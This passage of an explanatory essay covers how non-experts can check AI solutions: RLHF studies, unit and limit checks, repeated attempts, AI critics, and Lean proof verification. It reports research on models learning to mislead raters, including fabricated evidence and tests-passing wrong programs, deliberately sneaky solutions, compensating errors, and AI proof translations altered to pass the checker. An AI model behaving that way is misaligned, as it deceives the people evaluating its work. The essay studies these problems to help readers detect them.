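The division in step 2 should give 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each person pays $75. A reader can catch the error by noticing that three gallons cover 1,200 square feet. But the rest of the solution is right, and rounding up to a whole number of gallons makes the wrong figure look harmless.

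Kirchner and colleagues report that people in a pilot study found the sneaky model's errors harder to spot in later rounds. The study had only ten participants, and the researchers describe it as potentially flawed. Participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so they may have become tired or careless.

### Training a model to win approval

A more common kind of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people like. People rate or compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model is trained to earn high predicted ratings. If the raters miss some errors, the model can earn a high rating either by being right or by making mistakes they don't notice.

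*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it, using small models that are now well out of date. People had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers and programs before and after RLHF.

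| Task | Source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Ratings of arguments about similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | General ratings of chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training hardly improved the model's performance on either task. In the first version of the reading task, people's verdicts were wrong 42.9% of the time before the training and 58.5% of the time after it, which is worse than chance.

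In the programming task, the share of programs people accepted rose by 14.3 points after the AI's training and their error rate rose by 14.4 points, while the share of programs that were correct barely changed. If people had also accepted more of the correct programs, their error rate would have risen by less than their acceptance rate. Almost all of the extra acceptances therefore seem to have been of incorrect programs, which a general increase in trust would not explain. Nor did people put in less effort, since they spent slightly longer on each program after the training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

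Wen and colleagues found that, on the reading questions, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained more convincing made-up evidence, such as economic statistics. Before the training, its arguments sometimes started by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which revealed the error. The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read, so people relied more on running tests, and some of these programs passed every test people wrote.

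The programming result is less direct evidence about human feedback, because no person rated the programs during training. The researchers instead rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, after observing that people usually judged programs by writing a few simple tests. The two tests were a reasonable substitute for human ratings, since they agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another.

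When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This can be consistent with Kirchner and colleagues' finding that training for right answers made solutions harder to judge, because training for correctness and training for approval can cause different problems. Readers who can't follow a solution have a reason to doubt it, but they may have no such reason when the model has become better at winning approval. Neither experiment involved anything like a difficult proof, and neither shows how large these effects are in today's models.

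Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite its working for the reader. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now show users what seem to be summaries of a model's working instead of the full trace. A summary is easier to read, but it can leave out the step where the model went wrong. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people were slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones with a summary than with the full trace, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers asked an ordinary chatbot model for a short, clear summary and didn't train it to help readers find errors, so the experiment doesn't test Kirchner and colleagues' suggestion.

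## What can a non-expert check when the steps are too hard to follow?

One of the trainee physics teachers in Suárez and González's study wouldn't accept an AI's solution for the electric field near a charged rod because the integration was too hard to follow. The trainee could have tested the answer without integrating. From far away, a rod is practically a point, so the formula should approach the one for a point charge, in which the field falls with the square of the distance.

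Besides testing the answer, a reader who can't follow the steps can compare several attempts at the problem, ask an AI to look for errors, or rely on a proof that a computer has checked. All of these take some knowledge, though often less than following the steps would.

### Testing the answer

The simplest test is to put the answer back into the original problem. This usually takes only arithmetic, but it can't show that there are no other answers (x = 3 and x = 0 both satisfy x² = 3x), and it often doesn't help when the answer is a general formula.

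A formula in physics must have the right units. If a solution gives a force in kilograms, it contains a mistake. In *Sensemaking of physics equations*, Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out that this test takes little knowledge of the situation, because the reader only has to know the units of each quantity. But the test can't catch a mistake in a pure number, because pure numbers have no units.

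For example, the strength of sunlight at a distance r from the Sun is P/(4πr²), where P is the Sun's total power. Suppose a solution leaves out the 4π. The result still has the correct units, watts per square metre. But with the Sun's power (4 × 10²⁶ watts) and the Earth's distance (1.5 × 10¹¹ metres), the faulty formula gives about 18,000 watts per square metre, while midday sunlight delivers about 1,000. A reader who knows that figure can reject the formula because its result is more than ten times too large. If the solution had 2π instead of 4π, the result would be 2,800 watts per square metre, and a reader with only a rough idea of the right figure might not notice the error.

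Checking special cases can expose errors that checking units does not. Suppose a lamp of weight mg hangs from two equal cables, each at an angle α from the vertical, and a solution gives a formula for the force on each cable. If the cables hang straight down, each should carry half the weight. As they approach horizontal, the force should grow without limit, because less and less of each cable's pull is upward. All four formulas below have the units of a force.

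| Formula | Cables straight down | Cables nearly horizontal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| mg/(2 cos α) | mg/2 | Grows without limit | Correct |
| mg/(2 sin α) | Grows without limit | Falls to mg/2 | Fails both tests |
| mg/(1 + cos α) | mg/2 | Rises only to mg | Fails one test |
| mg/(2 cos² α) | mg/2 | Grows without limit | Passes both tests, but wrong |

For a 5 kg lamp with cables 75° from the vertical, the last formula gives a force of 366 newtons, while the correct one gives 95. Someone who used the wrong formula to choose cable would waste some money on cable stronger than they need. If a formula gave too small a force, they could buy cable that is too weak, and the lamp could fall.

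The reader also has to know, without relying on the formula, what should happen in the chosen case. Hardly anyone knows what the force should be at 27°, so that angle is not a useful test. Most people could work out that two vertical cables share the weight equally, but the horizontal case requires some sense of how forces combine. Hofmann and colleagues report that learners often choose cases that give correct but uninformative results.

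### Do students test answers without prompting?

Non-experts mostly don't check whether an answer makes sense. Hofmann and colleagues retell a well-known demonstration in which researchers told primary school children that a boat carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children combined the two numbers and gave the result as the captain's age.

Older students also tend not to test their answers. Hofmann and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which students almost never mentioned special cases when reflecting on their own solutions. In another study, students told to evaluate a result came up with few ways to do it.

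*Analytic Framework for Students' Use of Mathematics in Upper-Division Physics* (2013) reports that students rarely offered checks of their solutions on one exam. A check of units could have alerted 33% of the 40 students on one part that something was wrong, though it would have helped only 10% of 42 on another part. On a different exam, students were told to check the units and did so successfully. With units, then, students seem to have more trouble remembering to check than knowing how.

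Other tests take more practice. *Observations on teaching first-year physics* reports that many students, when asked to explain the formula for a projectile's range by rough argument, refused and derived it in the standard way instead. The 31 physicists Hofmann and colleagues surveyed at one university rated limiting cases as harder for students than units. Beginners may still be able to use extreme cases, since *Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving* (2018) cites research in which such cases helped grade-school pupils picture what was happening.

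Nearly all of this research is about students checking their own work, and people may be more willing to test a solution from a machine they distrust. But Suárez and González's trainees had listed units, signs and physical reasonableness as things to check, and those who had solved the problem later used such criteria. The others apparently didn't think of using them to check a solution without following its steps.

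### When several attempts agree

A reader can also ask the same AI again in a new conversation, or ask a different one, and compare the answers. This takes no knowledge of the subject, as long as the reader can tell whether two answers are the same. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right if the attempts tend to go wrong in the same way.

Suppose an AI attempts 100 problems twice and gets 80 right each time. If its errors are independent, it will be right both times on 64 problems and wrong both times on four. If two wrong answers match a quarter of the time, they will match on one of those four. The attempts then agree on 65 problems, and the shared answer is right on 64 of them.

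Suppose ten of the problems contain a trap that produces the same wrong answer every time, and the AI's other errors are independent. The last row of the table is the extreme case, where every error comes from a trap.

| Problems with a trap | Problems on which two attempts agree | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 98% |
| 10 | 81 | 87% |
| 20 | 100 | 80% |

In the last case, the second attempt doesn't help the reader, and more attempts don't solve the problem. With ten traps, a majority vote among many attempts would be right on about 90 problems, and adding more votes wouldn't improve that. Unanimity can even be a bad sign. If the AI made ten attempts at each problem, all ten would agree on a wrong answer to each of the ten traps, but they would agree on the right answer to only about 28 of the other problems, because ordinary slips would usually make at least one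 attempt differ. Only about 74% of the unanimous answers would be right.

Different AI systems can make the same mistakes. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five systems 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. One problem resembled a published calculation for five dimensions but asked about four. Gemini and GLM, which come from different companies, both used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. On the same problem without web access, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek all calculated lengths where they needed areas. Seeing three systems take the same approach would probably have reassured a non-expert.

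Disagreement is more informative because at least one of the answers must be wrong, but the reader can't tell which from the disagreement alone. In the example with independent errors, the two attempts disagree on 35 problems, and the first attempt is right on 16 of those. A reader who discards every first answer that the second attempt doesn't repeat would therefore discard 16 correct answers. Asking for a solution by a different method may help, because a trap in one method may not exist in another, though both solutions can still start from the same misreading of the question.

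### When the expert's answer is wrong

The best system in Chandra and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 problems right when it could search the web. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they looked again with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. In each case, the AI's answer matched the corrected solution.

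Other physics tests have had the same problem on a larger scale. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed 98 AI answers that had been marked wrong on a set of graduate-level questions. They attributed 86 of the rejections to faults in the test, four to the grading and eight to the AI. In another set, on the physics of materials, 30 of the 50 questions contained errors, and correcting them raised one model's average score from 61% to 87%.

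A novice who finds that an AI contradicts a published solution therefore shouldn't assume that the AI is wrong. The comparison was still useful, because the disagreement led the experts to find their mistakes. It would not have exposed a mistake that the expert and the AI shared, because there would have been no disagreement to investigate.

### Asking an AI for objections

An AI critic reads a solution and points out possible errors, so the reader only has to judge the objections. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to do this for computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones than it did. But these reviewers knew how to program, so they could dismiss a false report by reading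 the code.

A critic's invented faults matter more as solutions improve. Suppose 50 of 1,000 solutions are flawed, and a critic objects to 90% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones. It will object to 45 flawed solutions and 190 sound ones, so only about one in five of the solutions it criticises will be flawed. A reader who can't judge the objections will either reject many sound solutions or learn to ignore the critic.

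A novice can often confirm a counterexample but not a more technical objection, so it makes sense to ask a critic for a specific number or case where the step fails. For example, if a solution treats (a + b)² as a² + b², the critic could point out that when a = 1 and b = 2, the first is 9 and the second is 5. A critic may still be right even if it can't produce a counterexample.

A model that can solve a problem may still fail to find the mistake in someone else's attempt. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked models to find the first wrong step in 1,002 incorrect solutions to school word problems. GPT-4o chose the right step in 54% of them, and in 64% when it could also see a correct solution. On a harder set of problems, the figures were 39% and 44%. All the models in the study are now well out of date. Every solution contained an error, so the study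 could not measure how often models report errors in correct solutions.

Most of the models did better when they first rewrote the correct solution to follow the student's method, with as few changes as possible. On the harder set, GPT-4o's score rose from 44% to 49%, and the score of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, rose from 40% to 48%. This might also help novices, who could ask for the same kind of minimal correction and look for the first line that differs. But Qwen2.5, a model built for mathematics, often left the original mistake in place and added new ones later so that the final answer came out right, in which case the first difference would be at the wrong line.

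### Letting a computer check every step

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs. A program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, so the author can't leave the reader to work out why a step follows.

Lean's kernel would not accept any of the six faulty arguments as a proof that n² + 3 is a multiple of 4 when n is odd. It would reject the arithmetic error and the false warrant, and the argument that covers only 1, 5, 9 and so on would leave part of the claim unproved. It could accept the converse argument only as a proof of the converse, which is a different statement. Lean lets authors mark a gap with the word "sorry" or add their own axioms, but other people can search for both automatically.

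In 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 450 days. But a reader can know the theorem is true without reading the proof, because it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and another program confirmed that it proves the statement of the theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts have checked.

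Most novices will have to trust someone else's report that the check succeeded, which is still much easier than judging the proof. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes his attempt to run the check. He put the code in a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete his files, but his computer ran out of memory. The check succeeded after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

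### Does the formal statement say what it should?

The kernel checks that a proof proves its formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what the author intended. The Lean manual notes the same limit and adds that readers must trust whoever wrote any libraries the proof uses.

Buzzard shows how small the difference can be. He writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean for all natural numbers a, b and c. In Lean these include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, but no valid proof of it can exist. A mistake like this does little harm, since the author will find that the proof can't be finished.

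A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it harder. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made such a mistake in stating Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, it gives zero. So if the statement requires p + q − 20 = 0 instead of p + q = 20, it allows p = 3 and q = 3, because Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as zero. The same two primes work for every even number from 6 upwards. Six different checking programs correctly accepted the proof, because the misleading statement is true. A novice could have found the mistake by asking which two primes the proof gives for 20.

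Reading the statement can be much harder than this, because its meaning depends on definitions elsewhere. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. AI agents directed by the company's staff wrote about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days, and the work turned up 34 noteworthy problems in the published proof, which human mathematicians had written over decades. According to Xena, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to know what the theorem means. That would take a specialist, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions.

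Buzzard considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable for many kinds of mistake. If a faulty definition had removed a group from the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false and could not be proved. But a definition so loose that it let extra groups onto the list could make the claim easier to prove.

Sometimes the formal statement isn't the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 theorems among them that came with Lean code. The mismatch occurs in about 38 cases. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases proves the main theorem, but a reader who sees only that a paper comes with Lean code could easily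 assume it does.

A Lean proof also needn't follow the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. As an example, they cite OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and say that its written and Lean versions don't match. Such a mismatch can mislead a student who reads the written proof and assumes that Lean has checked each line, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the formal theorem is true.

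### Can the checker itself be wrong?

A proof checker can accept an invalid proof, though this seems a smaller risk for a novice than a misleading statement. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs and the proof happened to exploit both. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report.

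Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, concludes that an independent check is still worthwhile because a false proof needed two separate bugs to get through. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is less convinced and knows of no case where an independent checker caught a false proof that the main kernel had passed. That may be partly because such false proofs are so rare. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes a command Lean has since added that runs a proof through four additional checkers, one of which comes with a proof of its own consistency. The official kernel checked that consistency proof, so this checker and the kernel are not wholly independent.

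None of this helps much when the difficulty is turning a practical question into mathematics. Lean would verify the division in the earlier train problem, 207 ÷ 2.3 = 90, but the reader would still have to notice that 2 hours 30 minutes isn't 2.3 hours.
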